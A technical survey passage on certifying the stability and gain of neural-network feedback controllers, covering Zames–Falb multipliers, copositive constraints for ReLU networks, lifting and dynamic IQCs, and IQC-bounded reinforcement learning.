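Pauli and colleagues used a smaller example to test the effect of comparing different neurons. It is the inverted pendulum from the previous section, linearised about the upright position, with a time step of 0.02 s. The controller has two layers of five tanh neurons and no biases. They trained it on data from a model predictive controller that limits the torque to 1 Nm. They then certified it with the diagonal circle criterion, alone and together with each of the three kinds of acausal Zames–Falb multiplier.

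Diagonal Zames–Falb multipliers hardly improved on the circle criterion. Multipliers that compare neurons, either within a layer or across all ten, gave a clearly smaller trace and a larger ellipse. Pauli and colleagues plot these results but don't print the values.

In this loop, the loss arose between neurons rather than over time. A diagonal multiplier limits how a single neuron's gain can change between steps, but it still allows two neurons with the same input to have different outputs, as in the redundant network of the previous section. An off-diagonal entry in M₀ rules this out by applying the slope bound to the pair.

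All three kinds of Zames–Falb multiplier use the same filter with 20 stored numbers, so V always has 22 variables and 253 independent coefficients. For a network of this size, the improvement from replacing diagonal matrices with full ones required only 270 more unknowns. For the 64 neurons of the steering controller, the same change would add 12,096, more than the whole acausal problem contained. Pauli and colleagues used only diagonal matrices there, so their steering table does not show how much full matrices could improve the results for the vehicle.

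The neurons must also have the same slope bounds. If the local slopes lie between μ and ν, the constraint uses νv − w and w − μv, which are the same functions for two neurons only if μ and ν are the same. A group of neurons can use the widest slope range of any member, but this discards some of the local information about the others.

### The cost of biases and set points

Biases remove this advantage, because neurons with different equilibrium inputs have different shifted functions. Consider two tanh neurons whose inputs at equilibrium are 0 and 1. If the first input rises by 0.5, its output rises by 0.462. If the second rises by 0.8, its output rises by only 0.185. The difference between the input changes times the difference between the output changes is −0.3 × 0.277, or about −0.08, so the comparison is no longer valid.

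The inequality (vᵢ − vⱼ)(wᵢ − wⱼ) ≥ 0 holds for the original signals, because both neurons apply tanh to them, but it cannot help the proof. At the equilibrium its left side is (1 − 0) × (0.762 − 0), which is positive. The decrease condition adds this term, multiplied by a non-negative weight, to the change in V and requires the total not to be positive. Since the change in V is zero at the equilibrium, the weight must be zero.

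Comparisons of a neuron with its own past remain valid after the shift, because the neuron has the same equilibrium input at every time step. The same is true of comparisons between neurons with equal equilibrium inputs. A bias-free network can also lose the advantage when its equilibrium moves, as the steering controller's does on a bend.

The shift also removes the odd symmetry of tanh. For an odd function, (pᵢ + pⱼ)(wᵢ + wⱼ) ≥ 0 also holds, because the graph is symmetric about the origin. The matrices may then have positive off-diagonal entries, if each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the magnitudes of the other entries in its row, and likewise for its column. *Detecting Destabilizing Nonlinearities in Absolute Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Feedback Systems* (Gyotoku, Yuno and colleagues, 2025) calls these matrices doubly dominant. Every doubly hyperdominant matrix is doubly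 dominant, but only the doubly hyperdominant ones remain valid after the shift.

This affects gain guarantees as well as the size of a region. *Multipliers for forced Lurye systems with slope-restricted nonlinearities* (2025) distinguishes the ordinary ℓ2 gain from the offset gain, which concerns deviations from a constant operating point. A multiplier that relies on the nonlinearity being odd guarantees that the ordinary gain is finite, but not necessarily the offset gain. Multipliers without that assumption guarantee that both are finite. In one example, the circle criterion bounds the offset gain by 12.76, while the multiplier 1 − 0.68/z reduces the bound to 3.76.

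### Choosing multipliers since 2021

In a doctoral thesis at the University of Stuttgart, Pauli (2025) kept dynamic IQCs for the stability analysis, extended the analysis to piecewise constant set points, and added a reference governor, which adjusts the set point before it reaches the controller. The governor can enlarge the region of attraction considerably, so an engineer who is allowed to modify the loop does not have to rely on tighter multipliers alone.

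When the SDP has no solution, the multipliers may be too weak, or the loop may be unstable for some allowed function. To help distinguish these cases, Gyotoku and colleagues study the dual optimisation problem, which has a solution exactly when the original has none. If the dual solution is a matrix of rank one and meets a condition on signs, they can construct from it a function with slopes between 0 and 1 for which the loop has a second equilibrium. No certificate based on global slope bounds can then succeed, however many multipliers it uses.

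Their first example has two states and four neurons. The function they recover maps −0.93 to −0.05, whereas tanh would give −0.73. This proves that the slope bound is too weak for that loop, but not that the loop is unstable with tanh. A local sector would exclude such a flat function, so the remedy in a case like this is a smaller region rather than a larger multiplier. When the dual solution has a higher rank, the question stays open.

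Until 2026 it also seemed possible that Zames–Falb multipliers were the best that any analysis of a single slope-bounded function could do. This was the conjecture of Carrasco and colleagues described earlier. *On the exactness of a stability test for Lur'e systems* (2022) showed that the multipliers are exact for an enlarged problem, in which a multidimensional nonlinearity couples several copies of the plant. It conjectured that they are not exact for a single copy. Kharitenko (2026), in *Existence of stable Lur'e systems for which the O'Shea-Zames-Falb stability test fails*, confirmed this with the plant

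(1.1z + 0.6)/(z² + 1.8z + 0.9).

Zames–Falb multipliers prove the loop stable for slopes up to about 1.8408, and some function with slopes up to 2.1471 makes it unstable. Kharitenko's test proves stability for slopes up to 2.1466, which closes almost the entire gap.

The new test does not contradict the earlier result that the Zames–Falb family cannot grow. That result concerns forms that only multiply an entry of p by an entry of w. Kharitenko also allows products of two entries of p or two entries of w. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro supplied the first example of a form that this makes available. For two time steps, with x and y as the two signals of an increasing function, it is

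x₀² + x₁² + y₀² + y₁² + 1.5x₀y₀ + 1.5x₁y₁ + 2x₁y₀ − 4x₀y₁ ≥ 0.

The coefficient −4 is too large for a doubly hyperdominant matrix with 1.5 on the diagonal, but the squares compensate for it.

To find all such forms, Kharitenko considers every ordering of the last N inputs and zero. In each ordering, the gaps between neighbouring values are non-negative, and so are the gaps between the corresponding outputs. The form must be non-negative for all non-negative gaps, a property called copositivity. Checking copositivity exactly is intractable in general, so the computation uses a stricter condition that can be included in an SDP. The table shows the largest slope that each test certifies.

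| Time steps N | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zames–Falb | 0.2845 | 0.8035 | 1.7046 | 1.7336 | 1.8315 |
| Kharitenko's test | 0.3317 | 1.2304 | 2.0784 | 2.1466 | 2.1466 |

To rule out rounding errors in the solver, Kharitenko also gives an exact certificate in rational numbers for N = 4 and a slope of 2.

There are (N + 1)! orders, or 720 for N = 5, which is manageable for one neuron. If ten neurons share a function, two time steps already give 20 values and 21! orders, about 5 × 10¹⁹. The result shows that the description of a single tanh neuron can still be conservative after every Zames–Falb multiplier has been tried, but the test in this form cannot remove that conservatism for a network.

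Many recent certificates use constraints that require little computation. *Imitation Learning with Safety and L2 Stability Certificates for Boundary Control* (2025) uses local sectors from interval propagation for a tanh controller of a reaction–diffusion process. *Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (2026) uses one weight per neuron for a controller of small power grids. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) does the same for networks whose neuron outputs solve an equation instead of being computed layer by layer. For a tanh network like the steering controller, the measured times suggest starting with local sectors and a search over δ, then adding the causal diagonal multipliers. If the network has no biases and its equilibrium is at zero, comparisons between neurons are the next option to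 try, before acausal terms or a longer filter.

*Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2025) derives another family of multipliers for a single ReLU. This family contains every Zames–Falb multiplier for slopes between 0 and 1, and in the paper's numerical tests the certified stability margins are sometimes much larger.

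## A recurrent ReLU network: bounds on disturbance gain

ReLU consists of two straight pieces, and this gives it stronger constraints than the slope bounds that hold for tanh. Researchers have developed these constraints mainly for recurrent networks, which keep an internal state from one step to the next. In the simplest case the state follows

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B w(k), v(k) = C x(k) + d(k), w(k) = ReLU(v(k)),

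where d is a disturbance. This is again a linear system in feedback with neurons. The state may belong to the network, to a plant that the network controls, or to both.

Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. In a loop without biases, doubling the initial state and the disturbance therefore doubles the whole response. If such a loop is stable near the origin, it is stable everywhere, so there is no region of attraction to compute. The practical task is to bound the ℓ2 gain, which is the same for small and large disturbances.

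### Multiplying the sign facts across neurons

For a ReLU neuron, let s = w − v. If the input v is positive, then w = v and s = 0. If v is negative, then w = 0 and s = −v. So w is the positive part of the input, s is the size of its negative part, and v = w − s. Three facts describe the neuron completely:

w ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, w·s = 0.

For any given v, only one pair (w, s) satisfies all three. *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming* (2019) already used these facts to bound the outputs of a network outside any feedback loop. Linear inequalities such as w ≥ 0 can enter the proof directly in that setting, but not in a stability proof, because the decrease condition requires a sum of quadratic terms to be negative for all non-zero signals. Adding a term c·w with c > 0 would make the sum positive for small positive w, where the linear term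 outweighs the quadratic ones.

The remedy is to multiply the facts in pairs. For any two neurons i and j,

wᵢwⱼ ≥ 0, sᵢsⱼ ≥ 0, wᵢsⱼ ≥ 0,

and for a single neuron wᵢsᵢ = 0. If the inputs are 3 and −2, for example, then w = (3, 0) and s = (0, 2). The product w₁s₂ is 6 and the other products between the two neurons are zero. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks*, give each product its own weight and add them all up:

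sᵀQ₁s + wᵀQ₂w + 2wᵀQ₃s ≥ 0.

The weights in Q₁ and Q₂ multiply products that are never negative, so these two matrices must have non-negative entries. The same holds for the off-diagonal entries of Q₃. Its diagonal entries multiply wᵢsᵢ, which is zero, so they can have either sign. A matrix with non-negative entries off the diagonal and arbitrary entries on it is a Metzler matrix. Substituting s = w − v turns the sum into a quadratic constraint on (v, w) with the matrix

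[ Q₁, −Q₃ᵀ − Q₁ ; −Q₃ − Q₁, Q₁ + Q₂ + Q₃ + Q₃ᵀ ].

The slope bound between two neurons, (wᵢ − wⱼ)(sⱼ − sᵢ) ≥ 0, is a special case of the ReLU constraints. For ReLU, the left side equals wᵢsⱼ + wⱼsᵢ. The ReLU constraints allow different weights on these two products. They also remove the limit on the size of the weights, because the diagonal of Q₃ is free, whereas a doubly hyperdominant matrix needs a diagonal large enough to balance its off-diagonal entries. The products wᵢwⱼ and sᵢsⱼ have no counterpart among the slope constraints.

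The sign facts add little for a single neuron at a single instant. The only products are w², s² and ws. Squares of real numbers are never negative, so only ws = 0 carries information, and it allows the output to be either 0 or v, whatever the sign of v. The oscillation in the one-neuron loop that used only the gains 0 and 1 satisfies this equation at every step. It violates a sign fact only when values from different steps are multiplied, because w is 1.00 at one step and −1.00 three steps later, which gives a negative product.

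This assumes that the neuron's input is zero at the equilibrium. If a bias makes the neuron active there, its output can fall below the equilibrium value, so w ≥ 0 no longer holds for the deviations. If the neuron is inactive there, w ≥ 0 still holds but w ≥ v fails, because a small increase in the input leaves the output at zero. In a network with both active and inactive neurons, most of the product constraints between neurons no longer hold, much as biases in a tanh network invalidate the constraints that compare neurons.

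### Copositive matrices

The use of sign facts in stability proofs began with a simpler idea. By the small-gain theorem, a loop is stable if the gains of its two parts multiply to less than 1. ReLU has gain 1, so the linear part must have a gain below 1. However, the linear part only ever receives non-negative signals from the neurons, and its gain for such signals may be smaller. For example, the system y(k) = w(k) − w(k−1) has gain 2, which inputs of the form 1, −1, 1, −1, … approach. For non-negative inputs,

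Σ y(k)² ≤ 2 Σ w(k)² − 2 Σ w(k)w(k−1) ≤ 2 Σ w(k)²,

so the gain is at most √2, and a single pulse attains it.

Ebihara, Waki and colleagues bounded this smaller gain in earlier work. Their 2022 paper, *Stability Analysis of Recurrent Neural Networks by IQC with Copositive Mutipliers*, brings the sign facts into the IQC framework, so an analyst can combine them with Zames–Falb multipliers in one optimisation. Adding the sign facts cannot make the result worse. The paper uses copositivity, as does Kharitenko's test. The vector y that stacks s and w has no negative entries, so every copositive matrix Q gives a valid constraint, yᵀQy ≥ 0.

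Copositivity is hard to check exactly, so analysts restrict Q to sums of a positive semidefinite matrix and a matrix with non-negative entries, both of which are copositive. Every copositive matrix of size up to four is such a sum, but from size five onwards some are not, so the restriction can rule out useful choices of Q.

When Q covers all of s and w at once, the positive semidefinite part of such a sum contributes nothing to a stability proof, because its inequality holds for all signals, including those that no ReLU could produce. An optimiser can therefore drop it without loss, leaving exactly the family of weighted products above. *LMI hierarchies for stability analysis of ReLU feedback systems* (2024) uses non-negative matrices of this kind and notes that they already cover the static Zames–Falb multipliers.

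Richardson, Turner and Gunn (2023) derived similar products for networks in continuous time and used them to strengthen the circle and Popov criteria. Vahedi Noori and colleagues build on both lines of work in their discrete-time constraints.

### What a complete set of constraints guarantees

These families contain many valid constraints, but it was not clear whether they contain all of them. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*, settled the question for constraints at a single instant. The inputs of n neurons have 2ⁿ possible sign patterns. Each pattern determines whether wᵢ or sᵢ is zero for each neuron, so a quadratic form in v and w reduces to a form in the n remaining non-negative numbers. By the first theorem, a quadratic constraint holds for a layer of ReLU neurons if and only if all 2ⁿ reduced forms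 are copositive.

By the second theorem, the flipped ReLU is the only other function that satisfies the whole set. It keeps negative inputs and replaces positive ones with zero. No quadratic constraint can exclude it, because a quadratic form has the same value at (v, w) and (−v, −w). The theorem holds only for two or more neurons, because its proof compares the signs of different neurons. With one neuron, the zero function and the identity also satisfy every constraint.

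Completeness does not guarantee an exact analysis of a whole loop. The constraints apply at each instant separately, so they also allow a component that acts as ReLU at one step and as flipped ReLU at the next. A loop may be stable with ReLU but unstable with such switching. The proof also requires a quadratic V, which a stable loop may not have. Vahedi Noori and colleagues leave to future work the question of how conservative the complete set is for stability and gain analysis.

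The number of conditions in the complete set doubles with each added neuron, like the number of corners in the full-block circle criterion, so the complete set suits only small networks. In an example with four states and four neurons, where a factor α scales the neurons' effect on the loop, the weighted products prove stability for α up to about 0.699. The complete set proves it up to about 1.10 and gives smaller gain bounds. Computing 20 points of the gain curve took 22.1 s with the complete set and 17.5 s with the products, but the difference would grow quickly with more neurons.

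Copositive matrices in (s, w), together with the equations wᵢsᵢ = 0, express exactly the constraints in the complete set, although Vahedi Noori and colleagues take the gap between 0.699 and 1.10 as a sign that the complete set contains more. To prove this, take a form that passes the test for every sign pattern. The coefficient of sᵢwᵢ is free, because that product is zero for a real ReLU. If the coefficients of sᵢ² and wᵢ² are a and b, choose 2√(ab) for the coefficient of sᵢwᵢ. Hold the other variables and the total √a·sᵢ + √b·wᵢ fixed. The form then depends linearly on how the total is divided between sᵢ and wᵢ, so it is smallest when one of them is zero. Repeating this for each neuron leads to a single sign pattern, where the form is non-negative by assumption. The completed form is therefore copositive in all 2n variables.

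So the gap comes from approximating copositivity. Working in (s, w) requires one matrix of size eight to be copositive, and at that size the usual restriction excludes some copositive matrices. The complete set splits the same requirement into 16 matrices of size four, for which the restriction is exact.

### Lifting several time steps into one

To exclude a component that switches between ReLU and flipped ReLU, the analysis has to compare different instants. Lifting does this by treating several steps as one. For a loop without a disturbance, two steps of the state equation give

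x(k+2) = A²x(k) + AB w(k) + B w(k+1),

v(k) = C x(k), v(k+1) = CA x(k) + CB w(k).

This is again a linear system in feedback with ReLU neurons, but it advances two steps at a time and has twice as many neurons. The copies of a neuron at times k and k+1 count as two neurons at the same instant, so products between neurons, such as wᵢwⱼ, become products between time steps. Lifting over N steps multiplies the number of neurons by N but leaves the number of states unchanged. V only has to decrease from one block of N steps to the next. Lifting regroups the signals without changing their energy, so it preserves the ℓ2 gain.

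Vahedi Noori and colleagues tested this on the plant (2z + 0.92)/(z(z − 0.5)) from the discussion of Kalman's conjecture. The loop has one ReLU, and α is the feedback gain. The table shows the largest α for which they could prove stability, first with ReLU constraints and then with slope constraints.

| Steps in a block | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU constraints | 0.6516 | 0.6516 | 4.30 | 33.5 | 181.5 |
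| Slope constraints | 0.6516 | 0.6516 | 0.864 | 0.882 | 0.891 |

No method based on slopes alone can go beyond α = 1.087, the limit for fixed gains. Dynamic Zames–Falb multipliers reach this limit, and the ReLU constraints reach an α more than 160 times as large. The whole search for the largest α took about five seconds at each block length.

As a check, the researchers simulated the loop with α = 100 from 20 random starts, and every run converged. For this loop one can also find the true limit by hand. The neuron's input follows

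v(k) = 0.5 v(k−1) − α (2w(k−1) + 0.92w(k−2)).

Because w is never negative, v(k) is at most 0.5 v(k−1) once the initial values have passed through. While v stays positive, it at least halves at each step. If it becomes negative, it remains negative, so the neuron switches off and v decays to zero. The loop is therefore stable for every α, so the true limit is infinite. The certified limit is finite, at 181.5, but rises steeply with the length of the block.

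Lifting also tightens gain bounds. A second example in the same paper has four states and two neurons. As the block grows from one step to six, the bound falls from 7.56 to 3.13 with ReLU constraints and from 34.4 to 4.26 with slope constraints.

### Dynamic constraints for ReLU

Lifting compares only steps within the same block, so with blocks of two, it compares steps 0 and 1 and steps 2 and 3, but never steps 1 and 2. A dynamic multiplier avoids these gaps because its filter stores the last N values of v and w and moves forward one step at a time. *Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints* derived such multipliers for one ReLU and listed the case of many neurons as future work. Vahedi Noori and colleagues solved that case in 2026.

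The constraint adds up products of the form

wᵢ(k)wⱼ(k−m), sᵢ(k)sⱼ(k−m), wᵢ(k)sⱼ(k−m) and sᵢ(k)wⱼ(k−m)

over all pairs of neurons and all delays m up to N, with a non-negative weight for each. At delay zero the weights on wᵢsᵢ are again free. The weights do not change over time. Every term is non-negative by itself, so the running sum is too and the IQC is hard. The Zames–Falb constraints needed the rearrangement inequality at this point, because their individual terms can be negative for a general slope-bounded function.

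The test case is a network with two neurons and four states:

v₁ = −0.13/(z − 0.98) w₁ + 0.21/(z − 0.92) w₂ + d₁,

v₂ = −0.3/(z − 0.97) w₁ − 0.1/(z − 0.91) w₂ + d₂.

The term 0.21/(z − 0.92) w₂ means that an output of w₂ = 1 at one step raises v₁ by 0.21 at the next, and this effect then shrinks by 8% per step. The other terms work the same way. The second neuron thus excites the first, the first inhibits the second, and each inhibits itself. The table gives upper bounds on the gain from the two disturbances to the loop's output, w₁. A filter with horizon N and a block of N + 1 steps cover the same range of delays, so they share a column.

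| Constraints | N = 0 | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, dynamic | 4.017 | 1.554 | 1.300 | 1.136 |
| ReLU, static on lifted system | 4.017 | 3.761 | 3.410 | 2.357 |
| Slope, dynamic | 14.22 | 1.787 | 1.698 | 1.698 |
| Slope, static on lifted system | 14.22 | 8.910 | 6.473 | 3.308 |

In the first column the filter stores nothing and the block has one step, so the dynamic and static methods coincide. The ReLU facts reduce the bound from 14.22 to 4.017. One step of memory reduces it more, to 1.787 with slope constraints alone and to 1.554 with both slope constraints and ReLU facts. A filter that stores one step gives a much better bound than lifting over four steps, partly because V can depend on the stored signals as well as the state, whereas in the lifted analysis it depends only on the state.

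The value 4.017 also shows that a complete set of quadratic constraints at a single instant can still give a bound far above the true gain of the loop. With two neurons, the copositive matrices in (s, w) have size four, so they are sums of positive semidefinite and non-negative matrices. By the arguments above, the weighted products then give as good a bound as the complete set. No quadratic constraint at a single instant can therefore lower the bound of 4.017 as long as V is quadratic in the four states, although the dynamic constraints show that the true gain is below 1.136.

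Memory makes the optimisation larger because each additional step adds four variables to the function V. V grows from four variables and ten coefficients at N = 0 to 16 variables and 136 coefficients at N = 3. The average solving time rises from 0.46 s to 1.34 s with dynamic ReLU constraints, and from 0.39 s to 0.76 s with dynamic slope constraints. These times are for two neurons and do not indicate how the method would perform with 64.

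### Why a longer horizon cannot raise the bound

A certificate for horizon N can be reused for horizon N + 1. Vahedi Noori and colleagues give zero weight to all products with the new delay and make V independent of the newly stored values. The remaining terms are unchanged, so the old bound γ still holds, and the optimiser may find a better one.

This choice alone makes the left side of the LMI zero, not negative, when only the newly stored values are non-zero. Adding a small multiple ε of their squares to V fixes this. Since the stored values shift back by one place at each step, the extra term adds ε times the squares of values that the old filter already contained to the left side, and subtracts ε times the squares of the new ones. The old inequality was strict, so the left side is negative if ε is small enough.

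This argument applies to the exact optimum, so a numerical solver may still return a slightly worse value for the larger problem. For lifted systems, the same reasoning applies only when the new block length is a multiple of the old one. For example, adding the inequalities for two consecutive blocks of two steps gives a certificate for blocks of four, but not directly for blocks of three.

### How much room is left below 1.136

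The experiment provides upper bounds only. To see how conservative they are, one needs a lower bound, which any specific disturbance supplies.

For the slope constraints, the lower bound comes from replacing ReLU with the identity, w = v. The identity has slope 1, so every bound based on slopes must also hold for the resulting loop. That loop is linear, so its gain can be computed exactly. The gain peaks at about 1.698 for an oscillation with a period of roughly 17 steps. The slope bound of 1.698 is therefore exact for its class to the printed digits, and a longer horizon could not improve it. ReLU cannot reproduce this oscillation because it cuts off the negative half of every cycle.

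For ReLU itself, Vahedi Noori and colleagues give no lower bound, but the network is small enough to find one by hand. A single pulse d₁ = 1 produces an output of 1 and then nothing, so the gain is at least 1. The following disturbance does better by using the second neuron to prepare the first:

| k | d₁ | d₂ | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.120 |
| 1 | −0.026 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.108 |
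| 2 | −0.046 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.138 |
| 3 | −0.072 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.176 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1.103 | 0 |

During the first four steps, the pulses in d₂ build up excitation in the first neuron, while small negative values of d₁ keep it switched off so it does not inhibit itself. At step 4 the stored excitation adds 0.103 to the pulse in d₁. Afterwards both inputs stay negative and the output remains zero. The output has energy 1.216 and the disturbance has energy 1.106, so the ratio of their norms is 1.048.

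The true gain of this network therefore lies between 1.048 and 1.136, so the bound from the best certificate is at most 8.4% too high. The best slope bound is at least 49% too high, and the best bound from constraints at a single instant is at least three and a half times the true gain. Part of the 8.4% gap may arise because the lower bound is too low, since a more elaborate disturbance could achieve a higher ratio.

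Upper and lower bounds have already matched in one case for a network outside a feedback loop. Vahedi Noori and colleagues bounded the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change, of a network with three neurons. The constraints for this problem compare two inputs of the same network, and the complete set involves 4ⁿ copositivity conditions for n neurons, or 64 for three. The standard slope constraints gave an upper bound of 1.2528 in 0.3 s, and the complete set gave 1.1817 in 3.6 s. The largest ratio among ten million random pairs of inputs, which is a lower bound, was also 1.1817. Random sampling is less likely to succeed in a feedback loop, because the worst disturbance there is a whole sequence with the right timing.

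## Reinforcement learning kept within certified bounds

The certificates in the previous sections apply to networks with fixed weights. In reinforcement learning, the weights change while the loop runs, and the learning algorithm may try many unstable controllers before it finds a good one. This only wastes time in a simulation, but it can destroy equipment on a real plant. Two groups used IQCs to compute how far a controller can change without losing stability, and then let it learn within that limit. A group at Colorado State University limited the network's weights, while Jin and Lavaei (2018), in *Stability-certified reinforcement learning*, limited the derivatives of the function the network computes.

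### A network that learns beside a conventional controller

Testing every new set of weights and rejecting the unstable ones does not guarantee stability during learning, because switching between stable controllers can itself cause instability. The saturation example that contradicts Kalman's conjecture oscillates for this reason. *A Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning and Robust Control Theory* (Kretchmar, 2000) therefore separates static stability, which concerns fixed weights, from dynamic stability, which concerns weights that change during learning. The approach appeared in a control journal as *Robust reinforcement learning control with static and dynamic stability* (Kretchmar, Young and colleagues, 2001).

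The plant receives the sum of two signals,

u(k) = u_c(k) + û(k),

where u_c comes from a conventional controller and û from the network. The conventional controller must stabilise the plant by itself, so the network only has to improve performance. Its input is the tracking error, the difference between the desired and the actual output. Kretchmar uses a feedforward network with one layer of tanh neurons and calls it the actor. A second component, the critic, estimates the future tracking errors that follow from each combination of error and network output, and the actor's weights move towards outputs with lower estimates. The critic sends no signal to the plant, so the stability test can ignore it.

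### A certified range for every weight

To allow for learning, the test treats every weight as uncertain. It replaces the weight Wᵢ with

Wᵢ (1 + bᵢ δᵢ(k)), −1 ≤ δᵢ(k) ≤ 1,

where bᵢ sets the width of the allowed range. Kretchmar takes two constraints from an existing library of IQCs. One describes the neurons by their slope bound and the odd symmetry of tanh. The other describes a coefficient that varies slowly, and it limits both the size of the variation and its speed. If the test succeeds, the loop is stable for every sufficiently slow path of the weights through their ranges.

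Learning then alternates between two phases. In the stability phase, the algorithm starts with ranges proportional to the current sizes of the weights. It scales all the ranges by a common factor, which it doubles or halves until it has found one value that passes the test and one that fails. It then narrows the gap between the two values to about 5%. In the learning phase, the network trains until an update would take some weight out of its range. The algorithm discards that update and computes new ranges around the current weights.

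Kretchmar's first task shows how these ranges behave. The plant is y(k+1) = y(k) + u(k), and the conventional controller multiplies the tracking error e by 0.1. For a constant target the error follows e(k+1) = 0.9e(k) − û(k). With a single neuron and no bias, û = c·tanh(a·e), we can find the exact limits by hand. The neuron's ratio of output to input lies between 0 and 1, so each step multiplies the error by a number between 0.9 and 0.9 − ac. The error therefore shrinks at every step if

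−0.1 < ac < 1.9,

even when a and c change from one step to the next. At a = 1 and c = 0.5, both weights can vary by up to 95% without violating the upper limit. When ac has reached 1.5, they can vary by only about 12.5%. The ranges shrink to nothing as the weights approach the limit, and learning stops there. Away from the limit, the ranges interrupt learning but do not change its course. In Kretchmar's plot of a one-neuron training run, the algorithm computed five successive sets of ranges, all well inside the stable region.

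The guarantee has gaps. Each set of ranges has its own Lyapunov function. If the ranges change only finitely many times, the loop still converges after the last change, but the state may grow at each change and no certificate bounds the total growth. The IQC requires limits on both the range of the weights and how fast they change, but the published algorithm checks only whether an update stays in range. Because the actor's biases shift the equilibrium, a rigorous test also could not rely on the odd symmetry of tanh.

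### Two simulated tasks

For the first task, Kretchmar trained a network with three neurons for 4,000 steps, while the target jumped at random between −1 and 1. Adding the network reduced the sum of squared errors in a ten-second test from 33.20 to 11.73. But Kretchmar chose a weak conventional controller to leave room for improvement. A gain of 1 instead of 0.1 would remove the error in one step without any network.

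The second task, a mass on a spring with friction, is a better test of the safeguard because badly chosen weights can make the loop unstable. The conventional controller reacts to the error and to its running sum. After 20,000 training steps, the network had reduced the squared error from 246.6 to 76.3. Kretchmar trained it with ranges from the IQC test, with ranges from an older robustness test called µ-analysis, and without limits. All three methods produced similar final weights and performance. Without limits, however, the network passed through weights that put the loop into a sustained oscillation, and the IQC test found no solution for those weights. Checking only the starting and final controllers would have missed this problem, because both were stable.

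Only the IQC analysis is a proof. The commercial software for µ-analysis was based on the assumption that uncertain components do not change over time, which is false for a learning network, so Kretchmar treats its result as an indicator. The IQC software was an unsupported test version and took longer to run.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning Control Using Integral Quadratic Constraints for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Anderson, Young and colleagues, 2007) extended the approach from feedforward to recurrent networks. The repeated stability tests still required a lot of computation, and Knight (2008) introduced a bias term that reduces the number of tests needed during adaptation. Wang (2015) used IQCs in a similar way to find safe parameter ranges for a network that helps control several interacting outputs.

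### From neurons to partial derivatives

Jin and Lavaei object that the Colorado method needs the exact weights of the network and soon becomes intractable as the network grows. The steering controller from the earlier sections, with four inputs and two layers of 32 neurons, has 1,184 weights even without biases, and the test would need an uncertain factor for each. Their alternative ignores the inside of the network. It treats the policy, meaning the whole function π from measurements to actions, as one block and assumes only that its partial derivatives satisfy

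αᵢⱼ ≤ ∂πᵢ/∂xⱼ ≤ βᵢⱼ

for every output i and input j.

A quadratic constraint follows from changing one input at a time. Suppose that π(0) = 0 and that there are two inputs. Then

πᵢ(x₁, x₂) = [πᵢ(x₁, x₂) − πᵢ(0, x₂)] + [πᵢ(0, x₂) − πᵢ(0, 0)].

Call the two brackets qᵢ₁ and qᵢ₂. In the first, only x₁ changes, so by the mean value theorem qᵢ₁ equals x₁ times the value of ∂πᵢ/∂x₁ at some point in between. It therefore lies between αᵢ₁x₁ and βᵢ₁x₁. The same reasoning applies to qᵢ₂, and to any number of inputs:

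(qᵢⱼ − αᵢⱼxⱼ)(βᵢⱼxⱼ − qᵢⱼ) ≥ 0, πᵢ(x) = qᵢ₁ + … + qᵢₙ.

Each pair of an input and an output has its own sector inequality. As with neurons, we can multiply each inequality by a weight λᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and add them up. ReLU networks have no derivative at some points, but bounds on a generalised derivative can be used instead. If the bounds hold only in a region, that region must contain the intermediate points, as a box around the origin does.

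### The certificate

Jin and Lavaei work in continuous time. For a linear plant, the loop is

ẋ = Ax + B(π(x) + e),

where e is the random exploration signal that the learning algorithm adds to its actions. The plant must be stable without the policy, if necessary with the help of a conventional controller. Let V(x) = xᵀPx with P positive semidefinite, and write w for the vector with entries wᵢ = qᵢ₁ + … + qᵢₙ. The certificate consists of P, weights λᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and a number γ for which

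2xᵀP(Ax + Bw + Be) + Σ λᵢⱼ(qᵢⱼ − αᵢⱼxⱼ)(βᵢⱼxⱼ − qᵢⱼ) + |x|² − γ²|e|² < 0

for all x, q and e that are not all zero. The first term is the rate of change of V and the sum is non-negative for the real policy. Integrating over time shows that, for a loop that starts at rest, the energy of the state is at most γ² times the energy of the exploration signal. If the plant has a nonlinear part, it becomes an uncertainty block with its own IQC.

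The proof applies the derivative bounds separately at each instant, so the policy can change at any speed, or even jump, as long as it stays within the bounds. One certificate computed before training therefore covers the entire learning process, whereas the Colorado method has to repeat its test whenever a weight reaches the edge of its range.

The condition π(0) = 0 must also hold throughout learning. If learning changes the biases so that π(0) is not zero, the offset acts as if it were added to e. A lasting offset has infinite energy, so the bound no longer implies that the state returns to zero.

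### What the bounds leave out

The size of the SDP now depends on the number of inputs and outputs of the policy and not on its neurons. For the steering network there would be four signals qᵢⱼ, whether it had 64 neurons or 64,000. The drawback is that the certificate must hold for every function with the same derivative bounds. The following loop, made up for illustration, shows how much this can cost:

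ẋ₁ = −x₁ − k·π(x), ẋ₂ = −x₂ + k·π(x), π(x) = tanh(x₁ + x₂).

The policy's single neuron takes x₁ + x₂ as its input. The policy pushes the two states in opposite directions, so their sum decays as if there were no policy, and the policy's output decays with it. The loop is stable for every k > 0, and the neuron's sector inequality is enough to prove this.

Both partial derivatives of π lie between 0 and 1. These bounds also allow the function π(x) = x₂, which makes x₂ grow when k > 1. A certificate based on the derivative bounds exists for every k below 1 and for none above. The bounds omit the fact that both derivatives come from the same neuron and are therefore always equal.

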